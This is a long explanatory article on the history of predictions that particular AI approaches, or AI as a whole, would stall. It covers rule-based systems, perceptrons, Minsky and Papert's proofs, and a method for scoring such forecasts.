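# Predictions that one approach to AI would stall, and predictions that AI as a whole would stall

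## The approaches to AI and the predictions against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an infection. Researchers usually date the field from 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised a summer research project under that name at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Predictions that it would soon stall are nearly as old. Some critics predicted that a single approach, meaning a family of methods that share core assumptions about how to produce intelligent behaviour, would stop improving short of some goal. These paradigm-bound predictions left open what other methods might do. Other critics made field-wide predictions that machine intelligence would stop improving whatever approach anyone tried. A common reading of the history is that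 paradigm-bound predictions often came true while field-wide predictions kept failing.

The approaches to AI belong to two traditions, both present from the outset. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) traces one to researchers such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem-solving, and the other to researchers such as Frank Rosenblatt, who studied what networks of connected nerve cells can compute. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) reproduces short definitions of both traditions by the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. In the logic-inspired tradition, people design by hand both the symbols that stand for knowledge and the rules for reasoning with them. In the brain-inspired tradition, people design the procedure that changes the connection strengths in a simulated network,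 and the knowledge comes from data.

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Newell and Simon proposed that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Rosenblatt thought it was a mistake to start by specifying intelligent behaviour, because such behaviour is hard to specify, and preferred to build a system that could acquire it. Anyone who accepted that symbol manipulation was necessary had to regard a limit on rule-following programs as a limit on all machine intelligence, so in old forecasts a critic of one approach can easily sound like a critic of the whole field.

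### Programs that follow written rules

A rule-based program manipulates symbols by explicit rules that people have written. Suppose a program controls a simulated robot arm above a table of toy blocks and has two rules. The first is to clear whatever is on top of a block before lifting it, and the second is to clear a thing by putting it on the table. If a user asks for the red block and a green one is on top of it, the program applies the rules by moving the green block to the table and then lifting the red one. It can do this even though nobody wrote an instruction for that particular arrangement of blocks.

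Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the subject of his 1971 thesis, worked in a world of this sort and accepted typed English. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes it correctly answering whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. Its rules covered nothing beyond the table. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the impressive dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even among the blocks.

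A hand-written grammar applies the same idea to language. Linguists write rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" and "a noun phrase can be an article followed by a noun". A program can use these rules to split "the dog sleeps" into its parts, and a translation program can then rebuild the parts in the word order of another language. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh recalls two sentences from his student days that show the difficulty, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". They look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. Human readers can tell the difference because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Grammar rules don't include that fact, so someone has to add it, along with a great many others.

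Expert systems narrowed the goal to doing one specialist's job, and stored the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A simple rule for a computer factory might say that if an order includes a disk drive but no cable for it, the cable should be added. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, finds the rules whose "if" part matches the case, applies them, and repeats the process with any new facts. "Knowledge engineers" built these systems by interviewing experts, drafting rules, running them on test cases and tracing each wrong answer back through the rules that had produced it. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' computer orders into workable configurations, had 480 rules in its first release. The company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind many of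 the early expert systems, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional.

### Networks that learn from examples

A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. The perceptron, which Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, had only one layer of adjustable weights. The smallest useful example has two light-sensitive cells and one output, which switches on if the weights of the lit cells add up to more than a threshold. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, the output comes on only when both cells are lit. The training procedure finds weights that work by correcting errors. If the output stays off when both cells are lit, the procedure raises both weights a little, and if the output comes on for a single cell, it lowers that cell's weight. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine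 did this on a larger scale, with a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM.

A many-layered network has additional units, called hidden units, between its input and output. Suppose the output should switch on when exactly one of the same two cells is lit. No setting of two weights and a threshold can do this, but adding two hidden units makes it possible. One comes on when at least one cell is lit, the other comes on when both are, and the output subtracts the second signal from the first. Hidden units make training harder, because an error at the output might come from any of several connections. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated in a 1986 article in *Nature*, addresses this by working backwards from the output, calculating how a small change in each connection would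 alter the error, and adjusting every weight to reduce it. "Deep learning" means using networks with many hidden layers.

Language models belong to the same family. A language model is a large many-layered network, and its basic training task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given "the capital of France is", a half-trained model might divide the probability among several cities. Training on the real continuation strengthens the connections that favour "Paris", and the procedure repeats over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most current models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers proposed in 2017. Haigh explains in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this design is well suited to training on many processors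 in parallel. After the training on text prediction, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

### Which approach led, 1956 to 2026

| Years | Leading approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to mid-1960s | Rule-based programs and single-layer networks, side by side | Newell and Simon's theorem prover; Rosenblatt's perceptron |
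| Late 1960s and 1970s | Rule-based programs, including hand-written grammars | SHRDLU |
| 1980s | Expert systems | XCON |
| 1990s and 2000s | Statistical methods that learn from data | Parsers trained on large collections of text |
| 2010s | Many-layered networks | AlexNet, an image-recognition system (2012) |
| 2020s | Language models | OpenAI's ChatGPT (2022) |

"Leading" here means the approach that drew the most research effort and attention, and the boundaries are imprecise. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, the journalist Hao (2019) tried to measure them by tracking the words in the abstracts of AI papers posted to an online archive between 1993 and November 2018. Words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. Hao attributes this to rule-based systems needing too many rules before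 they could do anything useful, whereas machine learning extracts its rules from data. Researchers switched to deep networks later, after AlexNet, from Hinton's group in Toronto, won the annual ImageNet contest by more than 10 percentage points.

Hao also assigns each decade a single dominant technique, which oversimplifies the history. Her own account of the 1990s and 2000s describes steady competition among several statistical methods. She assigns all of the 1960s to neural networks, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that the two traditions looked equally promising early in that decade and that by 1970 only a few underfunded neural network projects survived.

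Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist whom Hao interviewed, expected the 2020s to follow the pattern of every earlier decade, with the era of deep learning perhaps soon over. By the end of 2026 that era had not ended, since language models are themselves deep networks. *Study of 7.2 million papers*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes a field increasingly organised around transformers and language models. It reports a preprint by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues which suggests that big breakthroughs draw researchers to the winning approach and reduce the supply of other ideas. This hypothesis is about where researchers put their attention and, as the newsletter points out, is not evidence that transformers have reached a technical ceiling.

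An "AI winter", a term researchers introduced in 1984, is a fall in funding and interest, like the slump that followed the expert-system boom at the end of the 1980s. Technical progress can continue during a winter. By the late 1990s, well into that slump, software on home computers could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech.

### The main cases, and why the difference matters

Most of the early predictions appear in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a report that refers to digital computers in general, though Muehlhauser reads it as aimed at the rule-based techniques of the day. In 1966 the ALPAC committee,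 a scientific panel sponsored by the American government, saw no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text. Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of the limits of single-layer networks in 1969. The applied mathematician James Lighthill's report for Britain's Science Research Council followed four years later. According to Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory. In 1984, when expert systems were in fashion, Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank objected that the technology relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques. More recent forecasts of a stall have mostly concerned neural networks, and now language models.

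Predictions that one approach will stall are still in the news. In November 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summed up a Stanford study as finding that scaling is hitting limits. Scaling means building larger networks and training them on more data with more computing power. The finding therefore concerns one way of improving one approach. To conclude from it that AI as a whole is about to stall, as readers easily might, one must also assume that nothing except scaling will bring further gains.

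*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how that premise can fail. It compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the usual measure for the basic stage of training. Their capability scores were nevertheless 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who correctly expected no improvement in text prediction between the two models, and concluded that capability would stay flat, would have been wrong about what most people care about. Text prediction is still a useful measure, since Lorica reports that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity across successive generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

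If the common reading of the history is right, a person who hears that AI is about to stall should ask which systems the forecast covers and give it less weight the more systems it covers. An investor or a legislator could use this rule without understanding the technology. But the common reading may partly reflect selective memory, because confident dismissals of a single approach have also been wrong. Networks that start from random weights now lead the field, but Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, one of the most widely used of its day, took only two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, because none had met "with any degree of success".

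## What a prediction of stalling says, and how to score it

Rich's two sentences are hard to score as a forecast because they include no date and no definition of success. Many old forecasts about AI have gaps like these, and a reader who fills them generously can often count a wrong forecast as right.

A forecast that anyone could check has four parts: the range of systems it covers, a measure of ability with a level those systems will not pass, a period, and a reason. An imaginary critic in 1965 might have written, "For the next 20 years, no program that relies on a hand-written grammar will translate newspaper articles well enough to print without an editor, because the right translation often depends on facts that are not in the grammar." Any newspaper could have checked this in 1985. If the critic had written only that such programs would stall, the forecast would be much vaguer, since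 the same programs might fail at news and keep improving at weather reports. Without the period, nobody could say when the forecast had come true. The reason helps readers judge whether the critic was right only by luck, for instance if the programs failed only because computers were too small to hold a full dictionary.

### A ladder of scope

Paradigm-bound predictions differ from field-wide ones in scope, and more than two scopes are possible. The invented predictions below use the same measure and differ only in the systems they cover.

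| Scope | Invented prediction |
|---|---|
| One program | "Our laboratory's translator will never produce a printable newspaper article." |
| One method | "No program that parses sentences with a hand-written grammar will ever do it." |
| One approach | "No program that works from rules written by people will ever do it." |
| All digital computers | "No digital computer will ever do it, however anyone programs it." |
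| All machines | "No machine of any kind will ever do it." |

Someone could accept the prediction about digital computers but reject the one about all machines if they think that brains do something no digital computer can do, but that engineers might one day build artificial brain tissue. Both predictions count as field-wide here because AI research has relied overwhelmingly on digital computers.

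Suppose that every grammar-based translator fails, but a huge hand-written list of phrases and their translations succeeds. Then the prediction about one method was right and the one about the approach was wrong. If the phrase lists fail too, and a neural network trained on translated documents succeeds, the prediction about the approach was right and the one about digital computers was wrong. The grammar-based translators fail in the same way in both cases, so a later writer can praise or discredit the critic just by choosing which of these predictions to attribute to him.

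### When a changed approach is still the same approach

It is much harder to tell whether a system belongs to a particular approach than whether it is a particular program or machine, because researchers keep changing their systems. Philosophers of science have had the same problem with theories, and the work of Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos suggests two ways of handling it.

Kuhn made "paradigm" a common word with his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He clarified the term in a 1970 postscript, partly because Margaret Masterman had complained that he used it in so many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysical assumptions. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a successful piece of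 research that gives other scientists new puzzles, ways of solving them and a standard for judging the solutions. The narrow sense can serve as a test, with two systems belonging to one approach if their builders work from the same exemplar. But builders recognise an exemplar by its similarity to their own work, and Kuhn held that no set of rules can replace that judgement. Two well-informed people may therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

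*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) raises the more basic objection that AI has no paradigm. It describes people pursuing incompatible programmes, and points out that the topics in the first half of the standard textbook have nothing to do with those in the second. This is a good reason not to treat AI as a single paradigm, but a weaker reason not to look for shared models within one school of researchers, which is all the test requires.

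In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) takes the research programme as the unit to be judged. A programme's members agree to protect a hard core of assumptions, and when a test goes badly they change the less basic hypotheses in a surrounding "protective belt". His example is an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian proposes that an unseen smaller planet is pulling it off course. When telescopes fail to find the smaller planet, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no dust, he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He never questions the laws of motion and gravitation, which are the core. Lakatos considered this good science as long as each change predicts something new and observations confirm at least some of the predictions. He called a programme that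 meets this standard progressive and one that fails it degenerating.

On this test, a changed system still belongs to the approach if its builders have left the core alone. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) described the core of a neighbouring field, the use of neural networks as models of the brain, as the belief that such networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations. The choice of any particular network belongs to the belt, so if tiny alterations to a picture fool a network but not a person, researchers should improve the network and keep the programme. Doerig and colleagues concede, though, that no rigid definition covers every project in the field, and that these projects share a family resemblance.

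Both tests can be applied to a perceptron with an added layer of hidden units. For Lakatos's test, the core can be the belief that learning representations from data is the essence of intelligence, which comes from the definition by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*. Extra layers don't change that belief, so the many-layered network is a new version of the same approach. Kuhn's test gives a less firm answer. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* treats perceptrons, backpropagation and deep learning as three stages of one approach, which suggests that the resemblance is easy to see. But the perceptron's training procedure has no rule for correcting hidden units, and researchers who adopted backpropagation were working from a different model. The most natural verdict is that the approach stayed the same and the method changed. Single-layer networks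 can never detect when exactly one of two cells is lit, so a critic who predicted this was right, but a critic who predicted it of all neural networks was wrong.

AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, is harder to classify because it combines search with neural networks. It looks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies using Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers wrote by hand. One neural network suggests promising moves and another estimates who is winning. Writers disagree about which tradition the program belongs to. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) treats it as a textbook case of the neural network tradition, in contrast to the rule-based chess program Deep Blue. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) instead describes the tree search as the master algorithm and the networks as its subroutines. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic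 AI* (2026) puts AlphaGo in a mixed class, since all its learning happens in the networks while the symbolic structure around them stays fixed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, also considers AlphaGo and its successors hybrids. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he points out that DeepMind's programmers built in the tree search rather than having the programs learn it from data. He adds that this design is closer to what he had been recommending, so a leading success of deep learning also supports the position of one of its critics.

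Neither test settles this dispute, because AlphaGo resembles both earlier game-playing programs and image-recognition networks, and it depends on both hand-written symbolic machinery and learned connection strengths. Its results are more informative than its classification. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that without any lookahead, the networks played about as well as the best tree-search programs, which simulated thousands of random games. The combined system won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0. Each half alone reached roughly the same level, and combining them produced the large gain. AlphaGo would have refuted a prediction that no computer could beat a professional, but not a prediction that networks alone would fail to, or that random simulation and tree search alone would fail to.

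### What happens when engineers add a component

Suppose a critic predicts that systems built on approach P will not score above 70% on some test within ten years. The systems reach 68% and stay there for four years. Then engineers add a memory in which the system can store and look up notes, and the score rises to 85% before the ten years are up. The critic and the engineers agree about every score, but the critic maintains that P stalled and that something else produced the gain. The engineers reply that the new system is P with a memory, so the critic was wrong.

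If both sides can redefine P after the event, they may never settle whether the prediction was right. A critic can keep the prediction from failing by removing from P whatever turned out to work, and engineers can keep it from coming true by adding whatever turned out to work. Lakatos saw the same problem in science. He wrote that scientists rarely write out every assumption behind a theory, so exactly what a test would refute is still unsettled while the test is under way.

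His notion of a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the programme's models, can settle some of these cases. Newton began with a single point-like planet and a fixed sun. He then let the two revolve around a common centre, added more planets, turned the points into balls, and later allowed for forces between the planets. He knew the early versions were false and knew roughly what would replace them. By this standard, the memory counts as P's if P's researchers already had something like it in their plans. If they took it from a rival school after their own ideas ran out, the critic has the better claim. If the critic wrote that P would stall because its systems cannot keep track of earlier facts, the memory confirms his diagnosis, even if his prediction is scored as wrong. Engineers can also test how much P contributes by running the memory with something else in P's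 place.

Arguments about whether a system belongs to a particular approach, like those people now have about language models, can help defend a prediction that the approach would stall, but not a prediction that AI as a whole would, because a system that scores 85% is a machine whatever people call it. That alone could make predictions about one approach look better in hindsight than they were.

Lakatos is less helpful on how long a halt has to last. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, notes that Lakatos gave no time scale for progress, which led the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" Branahl proposes a neutral third category, the stagnant programme, for fields such as parts of fundamental physics, where outside constraints prevent the experiments needed to test a theory. AI rarely fits this category strictly, since people can usually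 run a program and see how well it does. But an AI approach can also halt because it needs faster computers or more data, and it may start progressing again once they are available. A critic who blames the approach's basic design is therefore making a different claim from one who blames the hardware, even if both predict the same lack of progress.

### Claims that machines do not understand

Some of the best-known arguments against AI do not predict a stall. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back correct answers, so the people outside conclude that someone in the room knows Chinese, though Searle knows none. A computer running the same program also only manipulates symbols by their shapes, so Searle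 concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle was answering researchers, including Schank, who claimed that their programs literally understood sentences, a claim he called strong AI. He did not dispute weak AI, the view that computers are useful for simulating mental abilities. Searle stipulated that the room passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a written conversation. Someone who fully accepts his argument can therefore expect computers to outperform people at everything, and no future test score could prove them wrong.

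In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) count any statement about future AI that events could prove false as a prediction. They sort predictions into four types: dates and outcomes; scenarios, which describe what follows if something happens; plans, which describe what would work if someone tried it; and "issues and metastatements", which include problems with some or all approaches and claims of impossibility. Most stall predictions belong to the last type. Because that type covers both warnings about one approach and arguments against all of AI, the scope of each prediction has to be recorded separately. The paper also classifies the grounds for a prediction, which may be a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of experts or non-experts.

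To extract a prediction from an argument, a reader can ask what it would lead someone to expect. If the conclusion has no observable consequences, the reader can turn to the intuition behind it, write down the most reasonable version that events could prove false, and judge later whether that version is true. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement which amounts to "there is no proof of this statement". That conclusion puts no limit on what machines can do, but the intuition behind it suggests that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, which people can check. Some arguments yield very little that can be tested. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but this still allows a machine to beat every human in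 every situation a human will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions around the Chinese room. The first is that philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. The second is that researchers who believe simple rule-based programs understand will not succeed with their approach. The third is that, other things being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind. They judged the first two correct, citing the move away from rule-based programs, and thought it too early to judge the third.

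The prediction about rule-based programs is paradigm-bound and did well, but it is much less clear that Searle made it. When Armstrong posted the case study on the forum LessWrong as *AI prediction case study 3*, a reader objected that Searle's argument applies to any program at all, and that hindsight makes it tempting to suppose he was addressing the approach that later failed. The reader also said that rule-based AI failed because of the complexity of writing down common knowledge and reasoning with it, which Searle never mentioned. Armstrong replied that he had deliberately stretched the argument to get something testable out of the experience behind it, and had not said that the predictions were good ones. The objection seems right, because the extraction replaces Searle's claim about every digital computer with a narrower claim about one approach, and he is then credited with the narrower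 one. The evidence for the prediction about philosophy is weaker still, since researchers could abandon rule-based programs without any help from philosophers.

The 2014 paper warns of this danger. It cites Schopenhauer's advice on how to win arguments, which includes stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own, and asks readers to do neither. It also recommends judging only what a forecaster wrote at the time, because people misremember their past predictions as better than they were. It applies this rule to Dreyfus and disregards his later denial that he had called AI achievements impossible.

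### A rule for scoring old predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a way of grading forecasts. They split the forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments, rating each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or unclassifiable. A forecast passed if it had come true by 2011. About 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true, and 11% were unclassifiable. It is wise not to let forecasters or their admirers grade the forecasts, since two reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

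The following rule adapts these ideas to predictions of a stall.

1. Use only what the critic wrote at the time, and note the scope, measure, period and reason. Score separate claims separately. Leave out claims that put no limit on performance.
2. Give the prediction the widest scope that its wording supports. If the critic wrote "computers" but discussed only rule-based programs, score both readings and say which is which.
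3. Define an approach by the core that its own researchers accepted when the critic wrote. A new component that respects the core stays inside the approach. A component that relies on a rival's core makes the system a hybrid, which can refute a field-wide prediction but not a prediction about either approach alone.
4. Check the prediction at the critic's own deadline, with a year or two of leeway, or after ten years if there was no deadline. Ten years is an arbitrary choice, so check again at the end of 2026. The prediction held if no system within its scope passed the stated level, failed if one did, and partly held if the answer differs between the abilities the critic named. If the text gives no usable measure, call it unscorable.
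5. Judge the reason separately, since a critic can be right about a stall and wrong about its cause.

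## Single-layer neural networks

The perceptron is the easiest case to score, because its critics proved much of what they said about it. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for Frank Rosenblatt's project, held a press conference in Washington where he simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. A square appeared at random on the left or right of a field, and the program named the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, according to Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that machines of this kind cannot recognise some very simple patterns, however long anyone trains them. They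 also guessed, wrongly, that adding layers would be fruitless.

### What a perceptron computes

A perceptron decides whether a picture fits a pattern by adding up evidence. The picture falls on a grid of points, the retina, and each point is either lit or unlit. A set of features f₁, f₂, …, fₙ then test the picture. One feature might test whether three particular points are all lit, for example, and its value is 1 if they are and 0 if they are not. The perceptron's answer for picture X is yes exactly when

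w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + … + wₙfₙ(X) > θ

where the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. The features stay as the builder made them, which is why the network counts as single-layer even though signals pass through the features first. In Rosenblatt's Mark I, each feature took signals from at most 40 of the 400 light-sensitive cells.

Rosenblatt had a strong theorem in the machine's favour. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every picture, his training procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later recalled that he hadn't believed this at first. Minsky and Papert accepted the theorem but thought people made too much of it, because trying every setting in turn would also succeed eventually. The practical questions are how long training takes and whether a suitable setting exists.

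### Exclusive-or

The simplest pattern for which no setting exists is exclusive-or, the earlier example in which exactly one of two cells has to be lit. To see why, suppose a single threshold unit receives the two cells directly, with weights w₁ and w₂. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- With neither cell lit, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first cell lit, the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ.
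- With only the second cell lit, the answer is yes, so w₂ > θ.
- With both cells lit, the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the condition for both cells being lit, so no choice of weights can satisfy all the conditions.

The earlier solution uses two hidden units, but the problem needs only one. Olazaran describes a network whose single hidden unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both cells are lit. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each cell with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2.

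| Lit cells | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
| First only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | No |

Specialists knew the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them in a 1961 review, and added that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general procedure for training the intermediate layers.

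Exclusive-or alone is also a weak argument against Rosenblatt's machine. If the builder includes a feature that equals 1 when both cells are lit, a perceptron can compute exclusive-or with the same weights of 1, 1 and −2. To show a serious limit, Minsky and Papert had to work out how much of the picture the features would need to cover.

### Order, parity and connectedness

They measured this by what they called order. A perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any one of its features depends on, and a pattern's order is the lowest order of any perceptron that can recognise it. Exclusive-or has order 2. Perceptrons were appealing because they combined many small, simple observations made at the same time, and low order made "small" precise. Without some restriction on the features, there would be nothing to prove, because a single feature could compute the entire answer and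 the output unit could pass it on.

Some patterns that look difficult to detect have low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, which means that no unlit point lies on a straight line between two lit ones. A perceptron can therefore detect convexity with features that each check three points, however large the retina is.

Minsky and Papert proved that parity, which means whether the number of lit points is odd, has the highest order possible, equal to the number of points in the retina. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a guide to the book's mathematics, sets out the argument. Rearranging the lit points doesn't change how many there are, so a perceptron that computes parity will still do so if its weights are averaged over every possible rearrangement. Its sum then depends only on the number of lit points, t, and is a polynomial in t of degree no higher than the perceptron's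 order. Each time t increases by one, the right answer switches between no and yes, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold once for each point in the retina. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times. For a retina of 400 points, some feature must therefore depend on all 400, whereas those of the Mark I had at most 40 connections.

Large weights are also a problem. According to Liu's account of the proof, if each feature tests only whether all the points in some set are lit, and the margin between yes and no is fixed, the largest weight at least doubles with each added point. With 20 points, it is more than half a million times the margin.

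A figure is connected if all its lit points form one piece. Minsky and Papert's simplest proof about connectedness covers perceptrons whose features each depend on points inside a circle of some fixed diameter. The proof uses a figure with three parallel lines, much longer than that diameter. At each end, a short crossbar joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. The figure is connected only if the two crossbars go in opposite directions, because otherwise the top or bottom line is left separate. Testing whether the figure is connected is therefore a large-scale version of exclusive-or.

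No feature covers both ends, so moving the left crossbar from up to down changes the perceptron's sum by some amount L, moving the right one changes it by R, and moving both changes it by L + R. Let s be the sum minus the threshold when both crossbars go up. The perceptron classifies all four figures correctly only if s ≤ 0, s + L > 0, s + R > 0 and s + L + R ≤ 0. These are the four exclusive-or conditions with s in place of −θ, and they contradict each other for the same reason.

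The limit remains even if features can depend on widely scattered points, as long as the number of points per feature is capped. Liu states that the minimum order for connectedness grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of points. For a retina of 100 by 100 points with its opposite edges joined, Minsky and Papert reported that some features would have to depend on many hundreds of points. They also showed that the only topological property of a figure that a perceptron of bounded order can detect is its number of pieces minus its number of holes. This number is 1 both for a single solid piece and for two pieces of which one has a hole, so a perceptron can't use it to tell whether a figure is connected.

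All of these results assume that training adjusts only the last layer of weights. The results about order also assume that the cap on the features stays fixed while the retina grows. Without the cap, parity is easy to compute. For a retina of n points, a network can use n hidden units that are each connected to every point. The first unit turns on if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are, and so on. An output unit that alternately adds and subtracts their signals gives the parity. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each hidden unit depends on every point. Minsky and Papert would have said that such a network lacked the local observations that made perceptrons attractive.

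Minsky and Papert said explicitly that their theorems show the limits of one method, not of machines in general. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they wrote that their results did not mean it would be hard to build machines to recognise these patterns, since simple programs on ordinary computers could do it. Such a program can follow a figure from point to point. Liu describes one from *Perceptrons* that tests whether a figure is connected while storing only two positions at a time.

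As predictions, the theorems therefore have a narrow scope, an exact measure and no time limit, and they still hold in 2026. They are weak evidence of skill at forecasting, though, because a correct proof can't turn out false. A reader who concluded that single-layer learning would be useless would have been wrong. In 1959, Bernard Widrow of Stanford and his student Marcian Hoff devised a procedure for training a single unit, and engineers later used it in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone lines. Minsky and Papert had themselves written that simple learning schemes could be valuable where the features suited the task.

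### The conjecture about more layers

In their last chapter, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. They listed the perceptron's attractions, including its simplicity and its learning theorem, and saw no reason to suppose that these would carry over to such networks. They thought it important that researchers "elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for many-layered machines, or a deep reason why none had appeared.

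They thought such networks could compute interesting things, and pointed out that an engineer could build a universal computer entirely from threshold units. They worried that a network with no restrictions could compute anything, which would leave little to say about it, while a network with a cap on connections at every layer would still have a bounded order. But adding a layer raises that bound a great deal. If each first-layer feature takes in 40 points and each second-layer feature takes in 40 first-layer features, a second-layer feature can depend on up to 1,600 points. The parity theorem would then no longer rule out success on the Mark I's 400-point retina, though it would still do so on a much larger one.

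People often quote the remark without its hedge, the invitation to reject the judgement. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, a post to a mailing list on the history of words and phrases, omits the hedge and calls the judgement the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. Olazaran keeps the hedge but regards it as an insurance policy, protecting the critics from blame if someone did find a way to train these networks. With or without the hedge, the critics said which way they expected the research to go, so the remark can be scored as a prediction.

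The expectation was reasonable in 1969, because several good research groups had tried to train more than one layer and failed. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed 15 open problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier connections. Widrow's group found a method that worked in small experiments but could not turn it into a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this failure was a main reason he stopped working on neural networks.

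### Why researchers left, and how they read the proofs

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, gives the usual history, in which the theorems were correct but the AI community's interpretation of them led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for more than a decade. Olazaran's interviews support the point about interpretation but suggest that the timing was more complicated.

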